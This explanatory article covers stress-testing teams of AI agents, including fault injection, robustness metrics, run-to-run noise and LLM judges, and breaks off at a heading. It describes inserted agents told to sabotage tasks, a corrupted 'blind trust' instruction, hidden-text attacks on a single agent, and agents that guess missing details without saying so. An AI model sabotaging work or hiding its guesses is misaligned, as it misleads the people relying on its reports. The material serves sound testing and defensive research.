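# Adversarial stress tests for teams of AI agents: faulty instructions, conflicting goals, withheld information and inserted faulty agents

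## Teams of AI agents and the four kinds of stress test

An adversarial stress test is an experiment on how a team of AI agents cooperates. A tester takes a team that can do a task, deliberately changes one thing about it, and compares the outcome with a clean run, in which the same team does the same task without the change. The change, or perturbation, can affect the agents' instructions, their goals, the facts they hold or the membership of the team. These four options come from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, published it with government support.

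### Agents and teams

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. By itself it only turns one text into another. An agent runs the model in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code, observes the result and plans again. The software around the model supplies the tools, carries out the actions and keeps notes from earlier steps, which serve as the agent's memory. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps beforehand, though they note that errors cascade through workflows too.

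*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the institute's follow-up by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines a team, or multi-agent system, as two or more agents, at least one of which can affect what another does or knows. This wide definition covers agents linked by a written message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. It also covers agents that all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions.

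Few companies had deliberately built such teams when the institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, which start several worker agents to work on parts of a programming job in parallel. This scarcity is one reason so much of the evidence on how teams fail comes from experiments rather than incident reports.

A team of three agents is enough to show most of what can go wrong. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their test teams around a planner, a worker and a verifier, and one task was to identify two book titles. Suppose the user wants two books that people on an online forum recommend. The planner writes a request that specifies which forum to open and what counts as a recommendation. The worker opens the pages and writes down two titles with the posts that support them.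 The verifier compares the titles with the posts, then approves or rejects the result. In the simplest version of this team, the worker never sees the user's own words and the verifier never sees the forum, so each depends entirely on what the previous agent wrote.

The team structure, or topology, determines who sends messages to whom. Four patterns are common, and the same three agents fit all of them.

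| Structure | Who sends messages to whom | With a planner, a worker and a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent writes only to the next | The planner writes to the worker, the worker to the verifier |
| Fully connected group | Every agent can write to every other | The verifier can ask the planner what the user meant |
| Supervisor with workers | One agent hands out subtasks and collects the results | The planner briefs the worker and the verifier separately, and both report back to it |
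| Loop with a critic | A reviewing agent sends work back until it passes | The verifier returns the titles to the worker with objections |

Researchers do not agree on names for these patterns. The "flat" team of Zhou and colleagues is a chain with one extra line that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision, not a fully connected group. Their "hierarchical" team has a supervisor that briefs the worker and checks the evidence itself. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), "hierarchical" means one agent above two others that also talk to each other. Huang's hierarchical team lost the least performance of three structures when a member made errors, while Zhou's did as badly as the plain chain when messages got lost or damaged. These findings are compatible even though both teams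 are called hierarchical, because the teams had different links and faced different faults.

### Why test the team and not only its members

The Gradient Institute's guide is based on the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Reid and colleagues use an invented power cut to show one way that safe agents can be unsafe together. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but not ready for a full load. Another agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. Demand jumps and the substation fails again. Both agents might well pass if tested alone, because each used the word correctly by the standards of its own job.

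Evidence from real systems partly supports this. In a 2025 study of failed team runs, which the institute cites, Cemri and colleagues traced roughly one failure in three to miscoordination between agents. They attributed the rest to badly specified tasks or poor checking of results. One developer who answered the survey in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) went further and named coordination as the source of the biggest problems, ahead of failures in individual tools, though this is only one person's view. Agents still need to be tested individually as well as in teams, because an agent keeps all its weaknesses when it joins a team.

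Reid and colleagues name six ways in which teams fail:

- cascading reliability failures
- communication failures between agents
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model share its blind spots
- conformity bias, in which agents fall in with each other's errors
- deficient theory of mind
- mixed-motive dynamics

Their analysis covers only teams that one organisation configures and runs. In such a team, a tester can open every log, rewrite every instruction and replace any agent. When a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the company can do this only on its own side.

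The limit also excludes some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the categories of Cemri and colleagues with failures among agents that serve different owners and keep their own private records. Some failures appear only in the second setting, for example when one agent has a capability that the others never discover. Others, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, occur only when agents share a process. The follow-up from the Gradient Institute extends the analysis to teams that span companies. In it, Reid and colleagues warn that a firm can become part of such a team without noticing, because a service built for human customers becomes a mixed team once a customer sends an agent instead.

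### The four perturbations

Malformed or ambiguous instructions test communication, particularly whether an agent asks for information it lacks. In the book-finding team, the tester might delete the name of the forum from the planner's request. A robust worker asks which forum is meant, while a fragile one picks a forum and reports two titles from it without saying that it guessed. Reid and colleagues consider such guessing a real danger with language models, which may invent the missing details.

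Giving agents contradictory goals tests how they behave in a mixed-motive situation, where they gain from cooperating but each can also gain at the others' expense. Suppose the tester scores the worker on speed and the verifier on the number of titles it rejects. The worker then does best by skimping on evidence, and the verifier by rejecting good titles. Such a conflict can arise by accident within one organisation when two departments each set a sensible target for their own agent and never compare the two.

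Withholding data from some agents creates an information asymmetry, in which the agents hold different facts that matter for the task. This tests for weaknesses in theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and want, and to act on it. Suppose only the planner learns that the user has already read the forum's favourite book. The team can still succeed if the planner includes this in its request, but the planner will do so reliably only if it takes into account that the worker has no other way to find out. A bad result is harder to interpret than in the case of the missing forum name, because the planner may not have passed the fact on or the worker may have ignored it, and the only way to tell is to read the messages.

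Finally, the tester can insert a malfunctioning or hostile agent. For example, a worker instructed to be careless or to sabotage the task might return two plausible titles that nobody on the forum recommended. The tester then tracks how far the error spreads. If the verifier approves the titles and another agent orders the books, the mistake has become a cascade, the spread of an error through later agents until the whole task fails. "Byzantine" is an older term from distributed computing for members of a system that may misbehave in any way, including by deception.

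Reid and colleagues describe each of these perturbations in a single line, with no procedure or measurements, so the list is best read as a set of headings under which other researchers have done the experiments. No perturbation specifically targets monoculture collapse or conformity bias, though an inserted agent can bring out conformity bias. Elsewhere in the guide, the institute suggests programming one member of a strategy team to argue hard for a single plan, then checking whether the others weigh the plan or merely elaborate on it. Monoculture is harder to test for in the book-finding team. If the worker and verifier run on the same model, the verifier may miss exactly the errors that the worker is prone to make, and none of the four perturbations is designed to reveal this.

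### Benchmarks, attacks and outages

An ordinary benchmark gives a team a set of tasks under good conditions and counts how many it solves. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) object in *MAS-FIRE* that this count hides why the team succeeded or failed. They say a team may succeed because it is robust or because a retry happened to work, and it may fail because of faulty logic or because its structure left no way to ask a question. A stress test helps identify the reason by changing one condition and holding the rest fixed. If the book-finding team succeeds in clean runs but fails repeatedly when the forum's name is missing, the missing name is the likely cause.

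When testing the security of a single agent, testers look for an input that makes it break its rules, such as a web page with hidden text that gets it to reveal private data. The Gradient Institute classes its four perturbations as "red teaming", a term with roots in that kind of work, but uses it for deliberately triggering any failure, even one that involves no attacker. An ambiguous request can come from a hurried employee, for example, and the guide focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. The stress tests also evaluate the team as a whole. If a hostile message fools the worker, the attack on the worker has succeeded, but the team still passes if the verifier stops the damage.

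The guide lists environmental disturbances separately: tools that work intermittently, communication channels that drop out, tight deadlines, scarce resources and surroundings that change without warning. These can affect even an agent working alone. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested single agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long since superseded, while tools timed out, refused requests or returned partial data. The simpler of two agent designs recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, which Gupta attributes to its plain retry logic. The distinction is not sharp, because a technical fault can also be a coordination failure. If a channel drops the planner's request, for example, the worker never learns what to do.

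### From planted bugs to faults in language

Engineers have long tested their systems by fault injection, which means introducing a chosen fault at a chosen point in a running system to observe the effect. Hardware testers expose chips to abnormal voltages and temperatures. In the 1970s, programmers planted known bugs in their code and used the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. Engineers use fault injection mainly because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, as Zhou and colleagues explain. Ezekiel and Lomuscio, in *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, applied the technique to multi-agent systems before language models. They paired it with model checking, which searches the possible states of a formal model for violations of a stated requirement.

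Chaos engineering brought fault injection to live services. At Amazon, Jesse Robbins ran "GameDay" exercises that regularly caused major failures, and Netflix built a family of tools, including Chaos Monkey, that injected failures into its production systems. The aim was to learn whether the whole service kept running when part of it failed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extends this method to teams of agents and proposes inserting faults where one agent delegates to another.

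Faults are often harder to detect in teams of language-model agents than in the ordinary software for which the older methods were developed. In ordinary software, as Jia and colleagues point out, a fault typically ends in a crash, an error message or a timeout, all of which monitoring software can detect. Agents that coordinate in plain language can carry on with almost any text. If half of the worker's supporting posts vanish on the way to the verifier, the remaining message is still readable, and a verifier that does not notice the gap will approve it. Such a run is a silent failure, meaning that it continues after the fault with no error signal and ends in a wrong result. A respondent in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* described many failures in practice as "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

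How often teams fail silently depends heavily on the fault. In a study reported in October 2026, Zhou and colleagues delayed, dropped, cut or altered the messages of teams running DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) gave no immediate signal. About three quarters of the failures from incomplete messages were silent, compared with about a quarter of those from altered messages. When the worker's evidence did not arrive at all, no failure was silent. The study defined failure strictly. In one example, the final answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted the answer without the required evidence. Faults in language therefore do sometimes show, and those that stay hidden are mostly the ones that leave a readable message with something missing.

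Using less free text is part of the remedy. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that passes a booking agent a form instead of a paragraph. If the departure airport field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. With a paragraph, it would have assumed the head office's airport and bought the ticket. However, a form only catches omissions that its designer foresaw, and two agents may still interpret a field as simple as "deadline" differently.

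## How a fault is injected and its effect measured

A stress test follows much the same procedure for all four types of fault. The tester chooses a fault, where to inject it and how much to inject, then runs the same tasks with and without it. Afterwards, the tester checks that the fault reached its target, traces what followed and scores the outcome.

### Choosing the fault, the injection point and the dose

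A good test fault changes one thing and leaves the task solvable, because we can't learn anything about a team from its failure at an impossible task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) enforced this in tests of single agents. One language model altered each task, and another checked that the change affected a single source of information, kept the original goal and left a way to succeed. Some changes removed a fact the agent needed to work out the answer, such as a figure about the buyer in a corporate finance task. The correct answer stayed the same, and a simulated user supplied the figure if the agent asked. In the book-finding team, the planner would likewise have to know the forum's name and be able to answer the worker's question for the task to stay solvable.

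Where a fault is injected determines which real failures the test resembles. MAS-FIRE, a framework by Jia and colleagues, changes agents' prompts, rewrites their outputs or redirects their messages. AgentChaos, an open-source testing tool, works at a lower level and alters the replies agents receive from the server running the model.

| Injection point | What the tester does | What this can simulate | What it cannot simulate |
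|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (an agent's standing instructions) | Merges two roles, or orders the agent to trust a teammate blindly | A badly configured or corrupted agent | A fault that appears midway through a run or goes away |
| User request | Makes the request vague or contradictory | A hurried or confused user | A misunderstanding that starts between two agents |
| Message in transit | Deletes, delays or rewrites what one agent sends to another | Lost evidence or altered details | An agent that believes its own mistake, since the sender still remembers the correct version |
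| Routing | Repeats, loops or misdirects messages without changing their words | Duplicate messages, endless loops, messages to the wrong agent | Errors in what the messages say |
| Model interface | Replaces the model's reply with an error, a blank or a cut-off text | Outages, usage limits, incomplete replies | Messages lost between agents after the model has replied |

Even within one agent's conversation, the same error text can give different test results depending on its position. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave openly available models the same note about a failed tool call in several forms. Without the record of the failed call, Llama models made severe mistakes about when to stop. They avoided these mistakes when the record stayed in place and the note followed in a new message.

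Plain code can delete a message or break its format. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write faults that have to read plausibly, such as a false fact in place of a true one. This makes the faults harder to spot, but the wording can vary from run to run, so two teams may face errors of unequal difficulty unless the tester saves and reuses the text.

The dose is how much of the fault the team receives, or how often. AgentChaos can break a single model call, every call, a random 30% of calls or only the first three. These schedules imitate, respectively, a network glitch, an expired access key, a flaky connection and a temporary usage limit. A team that retries may recover from a single failed call but not when every call fails, so a robustness figure means little without the dose. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also varies how long faults last, and takes its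 mix of faults from incidents recorded in 1,774 software repositories.

### Running matched tests and tracing the fault

Each faulted run needs a clean counterpart that differs only in the fault. Zhou and colleagues sent both kinds of run through the same interception software, so any side effect of the software affected both. In the clean runs, the software passed every message on unchanged. In the faulted runs, they injected faults at three points: the request to the worker, the result returned by a tool or website, and the evidence sent to the verifier or decision-maker. They did not inject faults into the message that starts the task, because losing it could prevent the agents from working together at all.

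A scheduled fault does not always happen. The run may end early, or the agents may never use the tool that the tester meant to break. Zhou and colleagues checked the delivered messages against the originals, found that 318 of 16,200 scheduled faults had never reached their target, and excluded those runs from the analysis. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections worked. They reran the failed ones and excluded tasks without tool calls from the tests of tool faults.

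The tester then needs a record of what the fault did to later agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds tracing and fault injection to an existing team. It records a run as a set of nested "spans", one for each phase, agent step, message, tool call and model call. If the tester delays the planner's message, its span appears in the same place as in the trace of a run without the fault, but with a label identifying the fault. The tester can compare the two traces and look for the point where they first differ, though the tool does not yet do this automatically.

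Seyedghorban and colleagues demonstrated the tool by delaying one message by one second. In a team of two agents, this made the whole run about 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team that writes software, the average slowdown was about 59 seconds, but the median was only 6.6 seconds. This gap suggests that a few very slow runs dominate the average. Some of the slowdown may also be due to chance, since the results include no comparison between two sets of undisturbed runs.

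Fault labels must be removed from traces before the traces are used to test diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this for 275 runs of five agent systems and keeps the true fault and its location in a separate file. Without such labels, a set of fixed rules and a language model each identified the fault only about half the time on the AgentChaos tests.

### Scoring the outcome

Suppose a team attempts 100 tasks, once without a fault and once with one. It succeeds at 80 tasks without the fault, and at 44 of those 80 with it. The other 20 tasks fail both times. In the 100 runs with a fault, the team reacts to the fault in 60 and repairs it in 40. It finishes the task in 33 of the 60 runs where it reacts. Jia and colleagues defined the robustness score and the three rates for reactions. The clean-conditional loss and the silent-failure rate come from Zhou and colleagues.

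| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | Tasks solved both clean and under the fault ÷ tasks solved clean | 44 ÷ 80 = 0.55 |
| Clean-conditional loss | Tasks solved clean that fail under the fault ÷ tasks solved clean, counting only faults that arrived | 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45 |
| Occurrence rate | Faulted runs with a reaction ÷ all faulted runs | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Local success rate | Runs in which the reaction repairs the fault ÷ runs with a reaction | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |
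| Success rate after a reaction | Runs with a reaction that finish the task ÷ runs with a reaction | 33 ÷ 60 = 0.55 |
| Silent-failure rate | Failed runs without an immediate error signal ÷ failed runs | 29 ÷ 56 = 0.52 |

The robustness score and the success rate after a reaction are both 0.55 here by coincidence, since they describe different sets of runs. With 40 repairs but 33 finished tasks, at least seven runs failed even though the team had fixed the fault. The repair may have come too late, for instance after another agent had already used the bad information.

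The team also succeeded in 11 runs (44 − 33) without reacting to the fault. The fault may not have mattered for those tasks, or an agent may have guessed correctly. The robustness score still counts these runs as successes, so the reaction rates are worth reporting beside it.

That leaves 29 runs in which the team neither reacted nor succeeded. If none of them produced an error signal, all 29 are silent failures, which is 52% of the 56 failures but 29% of all faulted runs. Researchers need to report which denominator they use. For example, Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 20.7% among failed runs, which falls to 15.6% among all faulted runs with complete records.

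Faults that never arrive can also distort the loss. Suppose the tester meant to corrupt a tool's answer, but in eight of the 80 tasks the worker never used the tool and succeeded as usual. Leaving those eight out raises the loss from 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45 to 36 ÷ 72 = 0.50.

Xu and colleagues use a simpler measure, the relative drop in the total score. It differs from the clean-conditional loss whenever a task fails without the fault but succeeds with it. If five of the 20 clean failures had turned into successes, the total would have fallen from 80 to 49, a relative drop of 39%, while the clean-conditional loss would still be 45%. On one set of office tasks, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6, a relative drop of about 6%. The clean score came from only 25 tasks, so one more or one fewer success could account for most of that drop.

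### Separating damage from noise

Agents often behave differently when given the same task twice, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a model always take the most likely word, but small differences in how servers carry out the calculations still change the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents on three open models through 500 programming tasks, ten times for each set-up. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

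Results for individual tasks vary more between runs than the totals suggest. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini solved 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, about 24 in each direction. A tester who treated the second run as "faulted" would compute a clean-conditional loss of about 16%, even though no fault was injected. Noise always pushes this loss up because it counts only the tasks that went from success to failure. The amount of noise also depends on the agent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across agents on the same 50 tasks.

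Repeating the clean run shows how much of the loss occurs by chance. In the worked example, if eight of the 80 originally successful tasks fail in a second clean run, the loss without any fault is 8 ÷ 80 = 0.10, and the fault adds 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. About 72 of the 80 tasks would therefore have succeeded again without the fault, but only 44 succeeded with it. If chance failures occur independently of the fault, the fault caused about 28 ÷ 72 = 39% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail.

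*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) also corrected for differences between undisturbed runs. Kaplanski fed GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, its own output for 30 steps and inserted between 5 and 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of misleading text. At the highest doses, about 67% of runs ended differently from their undisturbed counterparts. But two undisturbed runs differed about 35% of the time, so the inserted text accounted for at most about 32 percentage points.

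The difference of 0.35 is an estimate, because another 80 tasks would give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the loss of 0.45, the range is roughly 0.34 to 0.56. For the extra damage of 0.35, the range depends on which tasks failed. It is about 0.25 to 0.45 if the eight tasks that failed the second clean run also failed under the fault, and about 0.21 to 0.49 if all eight passed under the fault. Both ranges exclude zero, so the fault did real damage.

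This calculation relies on a paired design, in which the tester runs every task in both conditions and compares each task with itself, so hard tasks count equally in both. Zhou and colleagues paired their runs and repeated each one three times. They calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole tasks instead of single runs, because runs of the same task are not independent. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so their robustness scores include an unknown amount of noise. This noise does not undermine the scores near zero, but it could account for differences of a few points.

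*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, June 2026) shows how large the noise can be when comparing teams. The study tested whether agents do better when they can learn from each other's failed attempts. It compared three designs using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks. One shared nothing, another gave the agent a summary of earlier failures, and the last added a warning whenever an agent repeated a failed action. Each design attempted every task twice. On the first attempt there were no failures to share, so any difference between the designs was noise.

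The gaps between designs varied widely from one round to the next. The design with no sharing beat the design with warnings by 10 percentage points in the first round of 100 tasks and tied with it in the second. Over both rounds it led by 5 points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. The summary design beat the warning design by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant difference, but lost by 3 points in the second. A team that stopped after the first round could have published the 18-point lead as a real effect.

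On the second attempt, when there were failures to share, all three designs in the first round solved 54% of the tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore detected no effect of sharing. They do not rule out a moderate benefit, because among the tasks that had failed the first time, the designs differed on only 8 to 17 per comparison, too few to reveal one. They also point out that seven of ten published coordination designs report gains below 12 points, though these gains may still be real because those designs used other models and tasks. The noise was close to zero when the same model handled airline bookings, but that check covered only 30 tasks.

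Testing both designs on the same tasks, known as pairing, reduces the number of tasks a tester needs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that detecting a 10-point improvement on a 50% success rate takes 249 paired tasks, compared with 388 per design if each design gets different tasks. A 5-point improvement takes about 1,000 even with pairing. Repeating the runs also helps. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. A tester can also remove the randomness. Woo and colleagues used software that always produces the same output for the same input, so any difference between two runs came from the change they had made. But most agents in actual use sample at random, and such a test leaves that behaviour out.

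### Checking the judges

Researchers also have to decide whether a team noticed or repaired a fault. With thousands of transcripts to read, they often give this job to another language model, known as a judge. To calibrate the judge, they compare its labels with human labels for a sample of the same transcripts.

The simplest comparison is the share of transcripts on which the judge and people agree. This can mislead when a label is rare, because a judge that never uses the label will still agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judges agreed on 80% of 360 runs about whether a robot team had reasoned wrongly. Kappa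 was only 0.17, which implies that they would have agreed on about 76% by chance.

Agreement between judges and people varies widely with the question. Jia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.94 between GPT-5 and people when labelling how teams respond to faults. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a judge of team transcripts reached between 0.51 and 0.73 against the majority view of four experts, depending on the kind of failure. The choice of judge and its instructions also matter. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), people labelled agents as withdrawing from coordination in 42.5% of 40 sample rounds of negotiation. Gemini 3.1 Pro with general instructions applied this label in 20% of the rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 with specialised instructions in 47.5%.

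If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge marks as true, and specificity is the share of false cases that it marks as false. Suppose that, in the worked example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 counted the 60 reactions in 100 runs. The corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5, so the team reacted in about 50 runs. Even if people had labelled 100 true and 100 false cases to measure the judge's errors, the confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 0.3 to 0.7.

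The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often in all the conditions compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without checking this. The assumption is more likely to fail in stress tests, because a fault changes what the agents write about.

In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) gave a booking agent the wrong destination for a trip and measured how often the team's messages contained false statements. When every agent could read every other agent's messages, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge scoring the messages had flagged any mention of the wrong city, including warnings that the booking agent had it wrong. Three new judges separated what agents asserted themselves from what they attributed to others, and the increase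 disappeared (−0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.004). Rodrigues withdrew his earlier claim that the error had spread through the team. His corrected result still depends entirely on model judges, because the human labels for a sample of 120 messages are not yet finished.

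## Ambiguous, contradictory and corrupted instructions

Researchers often group together three different kinds of faulty instruction. A vague request can be read in several ways. A contradictory request has requirements that can't all be met at once. A corrupted standing instruction leaves the user's request intact but misdirects one agent, for example by making its role unclear or telling it to trust another agent without checking. The example of the book-finding team shows how a tester can turn a sound instruction into each of these, and what a good agent would do.

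| Fault | Sound instruction | Faulty version | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | "Find two books that people on this forum recommend" | "Find some good books" | Ask where to look and how many titles to return |
| Contradictory request | "Return exactly two titles" | "Return exactly two titles. Return at least five titles." | Point out the conflict and ask which number applies |
| Unclear role | "You are the verifier. Compare the titles with the posts." | "You are the worker and the verifier. Find titles and approve them." | Ask the planner which of the two jobs to do |
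| Blind trust | "You are the verifier. Compare the titles with the posts." | "Accept whatever the worker sends as true." | Report that nobody is now checking the titles |

When nobody can answer an agent's question, the agent can state its assumption, for example that it took "good" to mean "recommended on the forum". This helps only if someone reads the assumption before acting on the result.

### How testers write the faults

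Testers make a request vague by removing or blurring a detail. Jia and colleagues turned "Sort by revenue descending" into "Organize the data appropriately". In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) were more careful. They had a language model mark the details in a request and rate how much the task depended on each one and how easily an agent could guess it. They then removed one or two details and ran agents on the result several times. If the agents always failed, the detail mattered, and if they always succeeded, they could work it out. The runs also exposed changes that had created a different task. For example, cutting the age range from a request for "all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent that carries it out has done nothing wrong.

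Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, based their changes on what people actually leave out of their questions. They collected questions that three junior researchers had put to an agent that searches the literature and writes reports, and compared the first wording of each with the final one. In 176 cases the first version lacked something. The most common omissions were the scope of the question (45%), a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

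A tester can create a contradiction by adding a requirement that clashes with an existing one. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a request for an email of exactly five sentences and added that it must contain at least ten. Human annotators revised any pair that a writer could reconcile, such as a limit of 150–200 words and an instruction to be brief. An example from Jia and colleagues might not have passed this check. It asks for a function that gives 10% off orders over $100, with a discount of no more than $5. Read literally, the two rules contradict each other, because 10% of such an order is always more than $10. But many programmers would treat the $5 as a cap and write a function that works.

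Faulty roles seem to cause few of the failures that people report. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts 36 role problems, 3.8% of reported issues, and six of those were only wrong labels in a log. The true share may be higher, since an agent that does the wrong job may not trigger an error message. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes a role prompt as prose that nothing enforces, so agents can also drift out of a clear role.

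### The MAS-FIRE results

MAS-FIRE, which Jia and colleagues published in February 2026, remains useful because it puts instruction faults beside other kinds of fault. It covers 15 fault types and three teams, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, both since superseded:

- MetaGPT writes software. Its agents work in a fixed sequence but share a pool of messages. Without faults it solved 99.0% of 164 programming tasks with GPT-5 and 89.0% with DeepSeek-V3.
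- Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A generator proposes an answer, a judge checks it, and a refiner corrects any errors the judge finds. It solved 87.0% and 78.3% of 400 questions.
- Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, here on a simulated shopping site. It solved only 37.8% and 33.0% of 251 tasks.

The table gives robustness scores, the share of clean successes that survived each fault.

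| Fault class | Faults | Robustness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan, missing key information | MetaGPT as low as 44%, Table-Critic above 89% |
| Memory | Lost history, overloaded context | MetaGPT above 90%, Camel about 67% |
| Reasoning | False facts | MetaGPT 45% with GPT-5, 23% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Action | Wrong tool, wrong values, malformed tool call | MetaGPT and Table-Critic mostly high, Camel lower |
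| Configuration | Unclear role | MetaGPT 24–32%, Camel 61–70%, Table-Critic 79% with GPT-5 and 91% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Configuration | Blind trust | MetaGPT 0%, Camel 0%, Table-Critic 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Instruction | Contradictory request, vague request | MetaGPT 13.7% or less, Table-Critic 17–41% |
| Communication | Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | MetaGPT above 93%, other teams not tested |

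Faults that ordinary software can detect did little damage. MetaGPT's code filtered out repeated messages, and both MetaGPT and Table-Critic usually retried a tool call that returned an error. Faulty instructions did far more harm, because software can't easily tell a vague or contradictory request from a sound one. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's better scores to its checking loop. But the two teams also did different work, and vague wording may do less harm to a question about a table than to a programming task.

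MetaGPT's collapse under instruction faults has at least two possible causes besides poor judgement by its agents. First, in some runs the agents recognised that a request was vague or contradictory but had no way to ask the user about it. Second, the scoring may have counted correct programs as failures. Jia and colleagues do not explain how they judged success after changing the request, but if they kept the original programming tests, a team that faithfully followed an added requirement would have failed them.

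Their figures also don't measure how often the agents noticed a faulty request. They report that the agents' reasoning responded to vague and contradictory requests in 100% of runs, but their list of responses includes failing to notice the problem.

### Does obedience do the harm?

Under blind trust, Table-Critic did much better with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-5, although DeepSeek-V3 is the weaker model. Jia and colleagues told the system's judge to accept the generator's answers without checking, and planted errors in the generator's reasoning. Table-Critic then solved about 221 of the 313 questions it had solved before with DeepSeek-V3, but only about 22 of 348 with GPT-5. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even with only one run per question.

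Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 did worse because it follows instructions more closely. They say its judge followed the order and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often questioned the errors anyway, which triggered the correction loop.

This is plausible, but a judge that obeys an order not to check cannot catch the planted errors, so a perfectly obedient model will fail unless another agent steps in. The result is therefore weak evidence that stronger models make teams less robust in general. A habit of ignoring instructions would be a weakness if the order were sound, such as never to approve a title without a supporting post.

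The evidence on how the judges behaved is also limited. Jia and colleagues report that GPT-5's judge accepted faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of the failed cases. That number is exactly 100% minus the robustness score of 6.32%, so it is probably the failure rate and not a separate count of the judge's decisions. DeepSeek-V3's judge may have rejected many answers whether they were right or wrong, which would have triggered corrections even if it hadn't detected the errors. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot in DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, since GPT-5-mini inserted them into the generator's own text.

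The study's other results give mixed support to the obedience explanation. Table-Critic also did better with DeepSeek-V3 when an agent's role was unclear, which fits that explanation. But MetaGPT and Camel scored zero under blind trust, with no reported advantage for DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 does tend to disobey bad instructions, this helped only in Table-Critic, the team with a correction loop.

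A better test would use more models and try the two parts of the fault, the planted errors and the order, separately and then together. If GPT-5 caught the errors under its normal instructions and missed them only under the order, obedience would be the likely cause. Giving the order without the errors would show how often each judge rejects good answers.

Jia and colleagues recommend that agents pause or raise a warning when an instruction conflicts with the evidence, and that designers add checks between the steps of a workflow. Prompts cannot stop a check written in ordinary code from running, but such a check can verify only things like whether a title appears in a post, not whether the post recommends it.

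### Whether agents ask

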